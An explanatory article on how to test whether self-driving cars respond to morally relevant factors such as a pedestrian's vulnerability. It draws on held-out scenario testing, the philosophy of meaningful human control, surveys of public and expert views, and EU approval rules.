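# Held-out testing of whether self-driving cars respond to morally relevant factors

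## What does it mean for a car to track a morally relevant factor?

Before a self-driving car goes on sale or into service, its maker tests the software in a large catalogue of traffic situations, mostly in simulation, and counts how often the car behaves acceptably. A car could score well for several reasons. The software may respond to factors that should govern driving, such as who is at risk and how badly they could be hurt. It may have encountered the test situations, or close copies of them, during development. Or it may respond to an incidental feature that tends to accompany the right answer. The car's behavior looks the same in all three cases until the car reaches a street that wasn't in the catalogue.

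Most moral decisions in driving are ordinary, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when passing and how fast to go. A car should approach a child at the kerb more slowly than an adult in the same spot, because children are more likely to step out without looking. Crawling over an empty crossing holds up traffic and benefits nobody. Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly concerned accidents, particularly "trolley cases", thought experiments in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, an essay in The Conversation by a philosopher who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, argues for looking at crosswalks instead. Above walking pace, no car is certain to stop in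 time for a child who runs out at the last second, but walking pace is too slow for people who need to get somewhere.

A car's approach speed can determine whether it hits a child who steps into the road. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on dry tarmac. It needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 21 from 50 km/h. If a child steps out 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops before reaching her, while the faster one hits her at about 40 km/h. Whoever sets the approach speed trades some of the child's safety against some of the passengers' time in every car that runs the same software.

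Regulators already deal with cases of this kind. In November 2026 the US road safety agency opened a recall query, a check on whether an earlier recall was adequate, into 2,895 cars operated by Waymo. The query concerned violations of school bus safety rules, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, because a child may walk out unseen from in front of it.

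Several considerations often bear on one manoeuvre. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put such a case to 18 experts on automated driving. A car on a road with solid double yellow lines catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Waiting behind the cyclist delays the passenger, squeezing past within the lane endangers the cyclist, and crossing the lines gives the cyclist room but breaks the law. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the rule against crossing.

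### From sensors to a path

The *decision policy* is the part of a self-driving system that turns what the car perceives into a planned path and speed. In a conventional design, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed a perception stage, which lists objects with their positions, speeds and labels such as "cyclist". A prediction stage estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The policy then scores candidate paths on factors such as collision risk, legality and progress, and a controller turns the best-scoring path into steering and braking. Engineers can write the scoring rules by hand. They can also replace some or all of these stages with a neural network. In the extreme case, the network takes in camera images and outputs a path directly.

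A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. One common way to train it to drive is by imitation. Engineers collect recordings of human driving, have the network propose a path for each moment, and adjust the weights to bring that path closer to the one the human took. Nobody writes an instruction to slow down for children. If the trained network slows down for them, it does so because this reduced its error on the recordings, but responding to anything else that coincided with human drivers slowing down could have reduced the error too.

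Imitation can also teach a car habits that nobody would deliberately program. The Conversation reports that, in a Portland study, twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white pedestrians, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A network that copied those drivers faithfully would copy this behavior too. Skin tone is a clear example of an *irrelevant factor*, which ought not to change the car's decision, whereas a *morally relevant factor*, such as a person's vulnerability or the likely severity of harm, ought to change it.

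A *scenario library* is a catalogue of traffic situations. Each entry typically fixes the road layout, the road users present, where they start and what they do, and gives ranges for some of the numbers. Varying the van's position and the walking speed can turn "Pedestrian walks out from behind a parked van" into hundreds of runs. The value of a run as evidence depends on how the developers have already used it. They use *training data* to set the policy's weights, and *tuning data* to choose between versions of the policy and adjust its settings. They should use *test data* for neither, so that the score estimates how the policy will do on new material. A team that builds fifty versions and keeps the one that scores best on certain scenarios has fitted its product to those scenarios, even though no weight changed in response to them. A *held-out test* therefore uses material kept out of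 both training and tuning.

### A definition of tracking

A scenario is a pair (*m*, *x*), where *m* is the value of one morally relevant factor and *x* is everything else, including the road, the weather, the other traffic and the colour of people's clothes. Let *B*(*m*, *x*) measure the policy's behaviour in that scenario, with larger values meaning more caution. For example, *B* could be the clearance the car leaves when it passes a cyclist, or how far it drops below the speed limit at a kerb. Let *m*′ be a value of the factor that calls for more caution than *m*, such as a child when *m* is an adult. The policy *tracks* the factor if it meets three conditions.

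1. Direction: *B*(*m*′, *x*) − *B*(*m*, *x*) ≥ δ, for every *x* in which the factor bears on what the car should do.
2. Stability: |*B*(*m*, *x*) − *B*(*m*, *x*\*)| ≤ ε, whenever *x* and *x*\* differ only in irrelevant factors.
3. Novelty: conditions 1 and 2 also hold for combinations of *m* and *x* that the policy did not meet in development, nor anything nearly identical to them.

δ is the smallest change in behaviour worth counting, and ε is the largest fluctuation the tester will accept, which should be well below δ. If δ is 5 km/h and ε is 1 km/h, a policy that passes an adult at 40 km/h and a child at 30 km/h satisfies the first condition. But if it passes the same child at 38 km/h when she wears a grey coat instead of a red one, it fails the second condition, and the coat may have caused most of the drop in the first comparison.

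The first condition is restricted because a morally relevant factor can be present without requiring a change in the car's behaviour. For example, the car need not slow for a child behind a tall fence, and it cannot slow further if it has already stopped. The second condition covers only part of *x* because *x* also contains other things that should affect the car's behaviour, such as rain or a narrow lane. A policy that ignored these for the sake of stability would be bad.

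A feature of a scene is morally irrelevant only if changing it leaves the risks, rights and duties in the scene unchanged. A ball rolling into the road is relevant even though the ball itself is not at risk of harm, because it raises the chance that a child will follow. A car that brakes for the ball is responding to that risk. Similarly, a car should wait for a stopped school bus even when no child is in view.

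The definition requires only that the car's caution increase when *m* rises to *m*′. It can be applied without a correct speed at a kerb, for which there is no agreed figure. Someone must still judge that caution should increase, and the formula takes that judgement as an input. Which factors belong in a test, and who has the authority to choose them, are separate questions.

### Four explanations of a correct response

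Suppose a car slows for a child at the kerb in a scenario from the library. One possible explanation is *memorising*, where the policy was exposed to this scenario, or a nearly identical one, during development. A neural network doesn't store past scenes, but one with enough weights can fit individual training examples so closely that its output on them doesn't predict its output on other scenes.

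The car may instead have learned a *shortcut*, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training and test data but isn't what makes it right. Suppose that every child in the development material wears a school rucksack and no adult does. A policy that slows for children and a policy that slows for rucksacks will behave identically on all of those scenarios, however many there are. A held-out test drawn from the same source won't distinguish them either, because it will have the same correlation between children and rucksacks. Only scenarios that include a child without a rucksack or an adult with one can distinguish the two policies.

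Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the same failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues, who built the original classifier, had chosen training photographs that would make it rely on snow, to test whether people would notice. The example shows how a shortcut works but isn't evidence of how often shortcuts arise unplanned.

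The third explanation is *tracking without reasoning*. Training has produced a reliable link between the vulnerability of the person at the kerb and the speed of the car, and the link holds in new scenes, but nothing in the policy amounts to considering that person's interests. A column of mercury similarly tracks the temperature of a room without reasoning about it, to borrow a comparison from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

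Finally, the policy might *reason*. It would internally represent that a child is present, that she may step out and that a collision at this speed would injure her badly. It would then weigh that risk against the delay from slowing down and set the speed accordingly. This explanation differs from the third in what produces the response, but the response itself can be identical.

| Explanation | Library scenario run again | Fresh scenario, usual cues | New combination of factor and cue |
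|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Correct | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Shortcut | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Tracking without reasoning | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Reasoning | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Behavioural tests can therefore expose memorising if they use fresh scenarios, and can expose a shortcut if they separate the right pair of features. The second condition is difficult to meet because the tester has to think of the right pair. For example, a test that varies rucksacks won't reveal whether a policy relies on the height of the kerb. A policy may also track vulnerability in daylight but rely on a shortcut at night, so results from one set of scenarios can't be assumed to hold in another without further testing.

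The last two rows of the table are identical, and more driving tests of the same kind will not make them differ, because a function that does no reasoning could match a reasoning policy's behaviour over any finite set of scenarios. Success in many unfamiliar scenes where several factors conflict can still make reasoning a more plausible explanation than a collection of separately learned links, and we credit other people with reasoning on similar evidence. This inference is weaker for driving because the output is only a path and a speed. A smooth function of distance, closing speed and vulnerability could produce sensible trade-offs across a huge range of scenes without any deliberation. Even a very high driving score therefore gives little support to the claim that the car reasons about a factor, although it does support the claim that the car's behaviour tracks it. Showing that the car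 reasons requires another kind of evidence.

### The tracking condition for meaningful human control

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, by way of a debate about weapons. Nozick held that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a tennis match. A viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final, comes back, sees Federer win match point and switches off the television. But rain had interrupted play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win that year's match. The viewer's belief is right, and she has decent grounds for it, but she would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Similarly, the policy that slows for rucksacks responds correctly to the child in front of it, but would do the same if she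 were an adult with the same bag.

Campaigners and governments had agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but had no detailed account of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control and sketched how they would apply to cars. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Their account allows the response to be probabilistic, provided it meets a threshold of reliability. A tester applying the (*m*, *x*) definition will need to allow this too.

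Their condition is broader than that definition in one respect, because their "system" includes the car's users, the roads and the traffic laws as well as the car. They suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a lane without cyclists. That car's decision policy would fail a test of whether it tracks a cyclist's vulnerability. A system can also meet their condition when someone uses it wrongly. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the system still tracks *his* reasons.

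The condition draws on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their view, a person is responsible for an action when it comes from a mechanism, roughly a way of deciding, that is her own and responds to reasons. Responsiveness has two parts. *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity* is the capacity to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates how both should work with the example of Matilda, who is waltzing and would not stop for $100 but would for $1,000. If she would stop for $1,000 but not for $1,001, something would be wrong with her, even though she would be responding to a reason. A car that slows for a child standing one metre from the kerb but not for one at 90 centimetres fails in the same way, so a tester should check a range of values rather than a single pair.

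The two parts can also fail separately. A car may not register the child, or may register her and leave its plan unchanged, and a bystander could not tell which had happened. A road test must require much more reactivity than the theory does. According to Cyr's *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, Fischer and Ravizza require an understandable pattern of receptivity but only weak reactivity, meaning that the mechanism would act on a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation where it recognised one. That standard may be enough for blaming a person who knew better, but a car that reacted to only one child in a thousand would also meet it.

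The theory's use of hypothetical cases carries over best to testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this theory, how a person would respond in other circumstances is evidence about what produces her conduct in the actual ones. The evidence is good only if the same mechanism is at work in both. In the encyclopedia's example, Frank plays the banjo because he wants to, while Jerry stands by, ready to make him play if he wavers. To learn whether Frank's playing responds to reasons, one has to consider what he would do if Jerry weren't there. Many cars have a separate automatic emergency brake that plays the same role as Jerry. If the brake would have stopped the car whatever path the policy chose, the stop is weak evidence about the policy, and the tester has to look at the planned path or switch the brake off.

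It is still unsettled whose reasons a car should respond to, and what kind of reasons. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on the car's behaviour. A driver's reasons for steering right might range from leaving the motorway, to going home, to getting an early night so that she works well tomorrow. The norms and values of a society are more distant still, and affect the car through laws and road design. A system can respond to reasons at one end of the scale but not the other. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his nearest intentions. It did not respond to his more distant intention of arriving alive, because it neither detected the lorry across its path nor adapted when he failed to take over.

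The word "reasons" can mean two things here. The philosopher Veluwenkamp, whom Suryana and colleagues follow on this point, distinguished *motivating* reasons, the considerations that move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. The passenger late for a meeting has a motivating reason to want the cyclist overtaken at once. The cyclist's exposure is a normative reason to hold back, whether or not anyone in the car has thought about it. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) take "reasons" to include intentions, goals and plans. These are in people's heads, so the definition leans towards the motivating reading, but the paper leaves open whose reasons count.

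The normative reading fits the theory's purpose better. A person acting under hypnosis or in the grip of an addiction still acts on desires and beliefs, so responding to those cannot be what distinguishes someone who is in control. A test of morally relevant factors also needs the normative reading, because such a factor is by definition one that *ought* to change the driving. Under the motivating reading, a car could pass the test by hurrying whenever its passenger was in a hurry. On either reading, recordings of human driving do not settle what drivers' reasons were. Preliminary work by Santoni de Sio and colleagues found that drivers' intentions do not necessarily match what they do.

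Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, breaks tracking into identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and acting on the result, and objects that weighing normative reasons may not pick out a single best action. This limits what a tester can count as a failure. When a car is behind the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines, waiting and crossing into the empty lane may both be defensible, so marking either one wrong would enforce the tester's preference. The test could still require any car that overtakes to leave more room when the cyclist is a child.

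## Which factors should a test look for, and who decides?

In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever determines whether the behaviour in a test was right. A program that sorts numbers has an easy oracle, because anyone can see whether the list is in order. There is no such check for how much room a car should leave a cyclist, and people often disagree about it. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues had 89 people at a Dutch university choose between pairs of actions that a self-driving car might take. The participants' agreement was 0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

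A test of whether a car tracks morally relevant factors needs a list of those factors and, for each one, whether it should make the car more or less cautious. People who disagree about what the car should have done may still agree on these, so the test doesn't require a verdict on the right action. The list could come from official rules, surveys of the public or experts.

### Rules from a government commission

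In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen people, chaired by a former constitutional court judge. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation. The ministry (BMVI) published the commission's twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

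The rules put human life above other legally protected interests. A car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. Before any emergency arises, it should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. When an accident is unavoidable, the rules forbid any distinction between people by personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but allow that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

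The commission declined to say what a car should do when it must hit one person or another. It argued that such decisions depend on the situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved. A programmer can't write down those circumstances in advance, although a court can weigh them afterwards. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the commission member Christoph Lütge, carries the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". A tester who follows the commission can therefore leave such dilemmas out of the pass mark.

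The rules help much less with questions of how much. They don't settle, for example, how much delay a small reduction in a cyclist's risk is worth. Taken literally, "as little risk as possible" would keep the car parked, and an expert Suryana and colleagues interviewed made the same point about aiming for zero risk.

### Asking the public

The best-known attempt to find out what people want is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. It collected millions of responses worldwide. Each question showed a self-driving car about to crash, and respondents chose who the victims would be by making it swerve or stay on course. Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey's respondents tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones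 and the young over the old. The preference for humans matches the German rules, but favouring the young contradicts them.

Critics complain that the survey resembled a game and offered only two options. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, add that nobody can tell why respondents spared children. They may have thought a child less able to get out of the way, or they may have held the "fair innings" view that everyone is entitled to a certain number of years and a child has had fewer of them. The difference matters for testing because a child's vulnerability is a reason to slow down at every kerb, while fair innings matters only when the car has to hit somebody.

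Gros and colleagues also object that the survey varied its attributes at random. That objection is weaker, because random variation is a standard way to estimate each attribute's average effect. A more basic problem is that even a perfect poll showing a majority preference for sparing the young wouldn't show that it is acceptable for a car to act on that preference. Similarly, drivers in Portland habitually keep black pedestrians waiting, but that doesn't make it acceptable for a car to do so.

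To learn people's reasons, Gros and colleagues asked 100 participants, all under 35, to rate from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) how relevant various attributes were to the car's decision in different scenes. Some scenes showed ordinary driving, and others showed a likely crash, such as brakes failing before an occupied crossing.

| Attribute | Crash likely | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
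| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Pedestrian's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Damage to the car rises from eighth place to second when nobody's life is at stake. Social status comes last in both columns, although it ranked fifth in the Moral Machine. To explain the difference, Gros and colleagues suggest that students are more progressive, that Europeans differ from North Americans, and that a forced choice pushes people towards a "least worse" option they don't really endorse.

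The way researchers present a scene also affects the ratings. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared 103 people who saw schematic drawings with 101 who saw 3D animations. In crash scenes, the pedestrian's responsibility scored 3.12 with drawings and 3.55 with animations. In ordinary scenes, damage to the car scored 3.81 with drawings and 3.11 with animations. The groups took part about a year apart, so the format may not explain all of the differences.

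Ratings don't show what people would give up for what, which was the purpose of the choice experiment with 89 participants. Each question offered two actions, plus the option of doing nothing. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility and age, legality, and environmental damage. Gros and colleagues then fitted a two-stage model to the answers. If one action falls in a lower band of physical harm, the model picks it regardless of everything else. Otherwise it adds up a weight for each feature of an action to get a score *U*. Leaving aside the option of doing nothing and any bias towards the action listed first, the chance that someone picks action A over action B is

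P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(*U*_B − *U*_A)).

Suppose the car can commit a minor infraction that leaves a cyclist calm, or stay within the law and leave her moderately distressed. With the published weights for low-harm scenes, the infraction scores −0.58 + 0.02 = −0.56, and the lawful action scores 0.02 − 0.53 = −0.51. The formula gives the infraction a 49 per cent chance, so a tester can't use the model to judge which action is better here.

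The final model predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between two actions, while guessing would predict about half. The individual weights are even less reliable, because many of the estimates were so strongly correlated that the team cut each set from more than twenty parameters to about fourteen. A tester who failed cars for departing from these weights would be relying on a model that mispredicted more than a third of the participants' choices.

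### Judging ordinary driving

The Agent-Deed-Consequence model holds that people judge an act by the character and intentions of the person doing it, whether it follows the rules, and how it turns out. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested the model on everyday driving, with 274 participants who had at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is late for the school run. The parent stops at a yellow light or speeds up, and the child arrives on time or misses school after a minor collision. Participants rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10. Following the rules raised the rating by 2.7 points on average, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1.

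The participants' preferred ethical theory made no detectable difference to the weight they gave each component. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, a press release, quotes one of the researchers as saying that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions". This overstates the result, because individuals within a school varied more than the schools did. Only 37 participants counted as deontologists, who judge acts by duties and rules, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The finding also rests largely on one story, about a yellow light, because the other story, about driving a cat to the vet, explained almost none of the variation in ratings.

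A follow-up by Cecchini and colleagues gave similar stories to 457 ethicists, about half of whom read them while the rest watched them on video. Viewers rated rule-following 1.7 points higher than rule-breaking, while readers rated it 1.4 points lower. The researchers had no compelling explanation for the reversal. A collision affected readers' ratings but hardly changed viewers' ratings. Only the driver's character had a clear effect in the same direction in both formats. It was also the strongest influence on 146 students who watched scenes on a 360-degree screen.

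Character is the component that a tester can use least, because a self-driving car has no driver, such as an abusive parent, whose character can be judged. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that smooth braking and courtesy at junctions could stand in for character, but their participants judged only human drivers. The outcome component also needs adjusting, because the stories reveal how the drive ended, while a car has to act on risks. A test should score the risk the car took, since a car that speeds past a hidden child has not driven well even if it misses her.

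Suryana and colleagues asked their 18 experts open questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into thirteen categories of reasons. Ten concern the driving itself: safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, the environment, social legitimacy, local custom, public acceptance and interaction with other road users. The other three cover constant monitoring, the driver's alertness and the handover of control.

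In the case of the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines, only the legal specialist said the car should stay behind, while several others said it should overtake. These answers don't show how all eighteen experts would have split, because the researchers asked what the car *would* do and only some experts volunteered what it *should* do. Although the experts agreed that safety comes first, they cited it both for staying behind and for overtaking. One thought staying behind avoided a risky manoeuvre, and another thought holding up traffic created risks of its own.

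### Shared factors, different weights

Harm to people comes first in nearly all of this work. The commission gives human life priority, the experts treated safety as non-negotiable, and every participant in the choice experiment said physical harm should always count. Vulnerability also has broad support. It appears in the commission's rules and near the top of the Dutch ratings, and one expert wanted cars to prepare for a pedestrian or cyclist who might not be there.

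Everyone lists legality too, but the weight they give it varies widely. It had the largest effect on the philosophers in 2025 and a reversed effect on the ethicists who read similar stories in 2026. Most of Suryana's experts treated it as conditional. In the choice experiment, 21 per cent of participants said that legality should never count, yet in high-harm scenes their group's choices penalised severe violations about as heavily as anything else. A tester can require the car to respond to the law, but has no agreed figure for how large a gain in safety justifies breaking it.

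### Age and fault

The sources directly disagree on age. The commission forbids a car to choose its victim by age, while Moral Machine respondents and the Dutch participants favoured the young. The commission also wants the least possible risk for vulnerable road users, including small children. These two rules are consistent because they apply at different moments. A car that slows for a child at the kerb is responding to the chance that she will step out, and it makes no one else less safe. But if it steers into the older of two pedestrians because he has already lived longer, it is using age to decide whose life matters more.

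Some ordinary scenes fall between these cases. In one example from Gros and colleagues, a car drives down a narrow street with a pedestrian on each pavement, one of them in a wheelchair. If the car moves over to give the wheelchair user more room, it leaves less for the other pedestrian, distributing risk according to their physical constitution. If it slows down, both are safer. A tester can require the car to slow down and treat the sideways move as disputed.

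Fault and vulnerability can conflict. Gros and colleagues cite the philosopher Kauppinen, who argues that an agent who can shift a risk from someone who isn't liable for it to someone who is must do so. Participants in the choice experiment leaned the same way, and minded harm less when the victim had run into the road than when somebody had pushed them. But the person who runs out without looking is often a child, who then ranks highest on both fault and vulnerability. Several participants gave fault less weight when the victim was a child, and many doubted that people who cause a danger should suffer the worse injuries.

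Suryana's experts treated fault as a sign of danger. They wanted the car to brake for a driver who runs a red light, and to allow for pedestrians who enter a junction even when the law gives no reason to expect them. Building on this, a test can require at least as much care around a person breaking a rule as around one obeying it, provided the extra care endangers nobody else. Whether the car may shift risk onto the rule-breaker to protect a bystander remains open.

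### A list for testers

None of these groups has the standing to decide which factors belong on the list. The survey participants were mostly Dutch students, the philosophers mostly North American, and the experts mostly Dutch, American or British. Gros and colleagues say that the choice of attributes belongs to the legislator. BMVI's commission wanted an independent body to review the guidance for programming cars, and a neutral body to keep a central catalogue of scenarios for developing standards and acceptance tests. A practical reason to keep the choice away from manufacturers is that they could leave out any factors their cars ignore. Until a public body decides, the evidence supports a provisional list.

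| Factor | Mark | What to expect, or what is open |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and severity of injury to a person | Should change behaviour | More caution as either rises |
| Vulnerability, where extra care endangers nobody else | Should change behaviour | Lower speed or more room |
| A person in the path, as opposed to an animal or object | Should change behaviour | Accept damage to spare the person |
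| Right of way and traffic law | Should change behaviour | Comply where that is at least as safe |
| Gender, skin tone, social status | Should not | No difference |
| Age or disability as a ground for choosing a victim | Disputed | The commission forbids it; many respondents favour the young |
| Fault of the person at risk | Disputed | Whether risk may shift onto them |
| Number of people at risk | Disputed | Fewer injuries, or no trading of victims |
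| Passengers' time | Disputed | How much delay a small risk justifies |

For the disputed rows, a tester can measure the behaviour and publish it without a pass or fail, for example by reporting how much closer a car passes to a jaywalker than to someone on a crossing. A regulator can then see what position the manufacturer has taken, perhaps unintentionally. The tester can also ask the manufacturer to declare its position beforehand and fail the car if it behaves differently.

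Some scenarios avoid the dispute. The choice experiment included a question in which one action was better in every respect, to catch participants who weren't paying attention, and a car can be tested the same way. If waiting behind the cyclist is safer, lawful and no slower than overtaking, then waiting is the better choice however much weight anyone gives to safety, law and time, and a car that overtakes has failed. Paired scenarios don't even require a judgement about the right action in either scene, since they can check how behaviour changes between the two.

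## What do today's approval tests establish?

Some of the factors on this list are already in European law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the terms for approving driverless vehicles in the EU. It requires a vehicle to give the highest priority to protecting human life and, when a risk to life is unavoidable, not to weigh people by their personal characteristics. An approved vehicle has therefore met a legal standard that includes some moral requirements, but how far anyone has tested those requirements depends on the approval procedure.

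In the EU, an authority examines each type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it, a system called *type approval*. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a framework meant to work with both systems, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm Sidley.

### The steps of an approval

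The EU regulation covers driverless shuttle services in a town centre, vehicles that run between two fixed points, and cars that park themselves, but not cars that drive themselves wherever their owners want to go.

The company first defines the *operational design domain*, the conditions it designed the system for, such as particular streets, weather and times of day. An approval for dry streets in daylight doesn't establish how the system will perform in snow at night.

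The authority audits the company's *safety management system*, which is its procedures for finding hazards, controlling software changes and learning from incidents. For the vehicle itself, the company writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. For example, the company might claim that the shuttle copes with pedestrians who step out between parked cars, argue for this from the range of the sensors and the strength of the brakes, and support the argument with test results.

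Those results come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can run thousands of variations without endangering anyone. Track tests check that the real vehicle brakes as the simulated one did, and road driving exposes it to unscripted situations. Because so much depends on the simulator, the EU and UN rules require evidence that it is credible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, complained that the UN draft's requirements extended even to the qualifications of individual staff.

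The authority, or a technical service acting for it, then verifies the company's argument through spot checks and tests. Once the shuttles are in service, the company must monitor them and report on their safety.

A driving exam alone couldn't replace this paperwork. The EU regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. The EU has limited most driverless types to 1,500 registrations a year. A fleet of that size, running day and night, would need about nine months to complete 10 million hours, and one death more or less would greatly change the result. So the manufacturer has to use other evidence to argue that the vehicles are safe before they carry passengers.

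### From a description to a single test

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional* scenario describes the situation in words, a *logical* scenario gives a range for each quantity, and a *concrete* scenario fixes every value so that engineers can run it in a simulator or on a test track. One example in the EU regulation is a pedestrian crossing the road outside a crosswalk, in which case the vehicle should yield, slow down or stop. The three levels might look like this for that example, with ranges chosen here for illustration.

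| Level | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian crosses the road outside a crosswalk |
| Logical | Car at 20–60 km/h; pedestrian at 3–5 km/h; she steps out 15–60 m ahead; day, dusk or night |
| Concrete | Car at 50 km/h; pedestrian at 5 km/h; she steps out 35 m ahead; dusk |

Varying the car's speed in steps of 5 km/h, the pedestrian's speed in steps of 0.5 km/h and the distance in steps of 5 metres gives 1,350 concrete tests. All of them use the same pedestrian, because the logical scenario has no parameter for age or height. Passing them all would not show whether a car treats a child differently from an adult.

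The manufacturer has to support its choice of ranges with evidence, such as accident data and recordings of real driving. The ranges should also include foreseeable values that no database contains yet. Technical standards help with parts of this work. For example, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems* gives guidance on demonstrating safety from design through monitoring after deployment, but it does not set a test.

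For some scenarios, the EU regulation supplies the numbers itself. One concerns a road user who cuts into the vehicle's lane. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment exceeds

*v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where *v* is the speed at which the vehicle is closing on the other road user, β is its maximum deceleration, ρ is the delay before it starts braking and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers wear seat belts, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. If it is closing on a cyclist at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the threshold is 0.69 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds, or a gap of just under 8 metres. The duty applies only if the cyclist was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. When someone cuts in closer than the threshold, the vehicle may give up on avoiding the collision and try to soften it, but only if the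 manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

### Requirements with and without numbers

When passengers are standing, as they might be in a shuttle, β drops to 2.4 m/s² for a vehicle that cuts in but stays at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian or cyclist. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the shuttle must avoid a car that cuts in more than 1.9 seconds ahead and a cyclist who cuts in more than about 0.85 seconds ahead. The regulation allows a greater risk of passengers falling over when the road user in front is a pedestrian or cyclist, who is not protected by a vehicle body.

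This is a rare approval figure that depends on who is at risk. But each threshold is a minimum for one kind of encounter, so a shuttle could meet both by braking as hard as possible for everything, without distinguishing between the two kinds.

| Factor | EU requirement | Figure in the published scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a person | Highest priority to protecting human life | Avoid a pedestrian in plain view, crossing at up to 5 km/h, when driving at up to 60 km/h |
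| Vulnerability | Anticipate pedestrians and cyclists; vulnerability "should" count in an emergency | Harder braking where passengers stand |
| Right of way | Obey traffic rules | Leave enough time that traffic with priority never has to brake harder than 3 m/s² |
| Personal characteristics | No weighting when a risk to life is unavoidable | None |
| People outside or inside the vehicle | Those outside must not come second | None |

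The published figures don't specify how fast a car should approach a child at the kerb. If a pedestrian or cyclist emerges from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A car travelling at 50 km/h that detects a child 12 metres ahead and hits her at 40 km/h would fail. But this requirement covers only the car's response after she appears. The regulation also requires "anticipatory behaviour" around hidden pedestrians, which would include slowing beside a row of parked vans, but its minimum scenarios set no speed for this.

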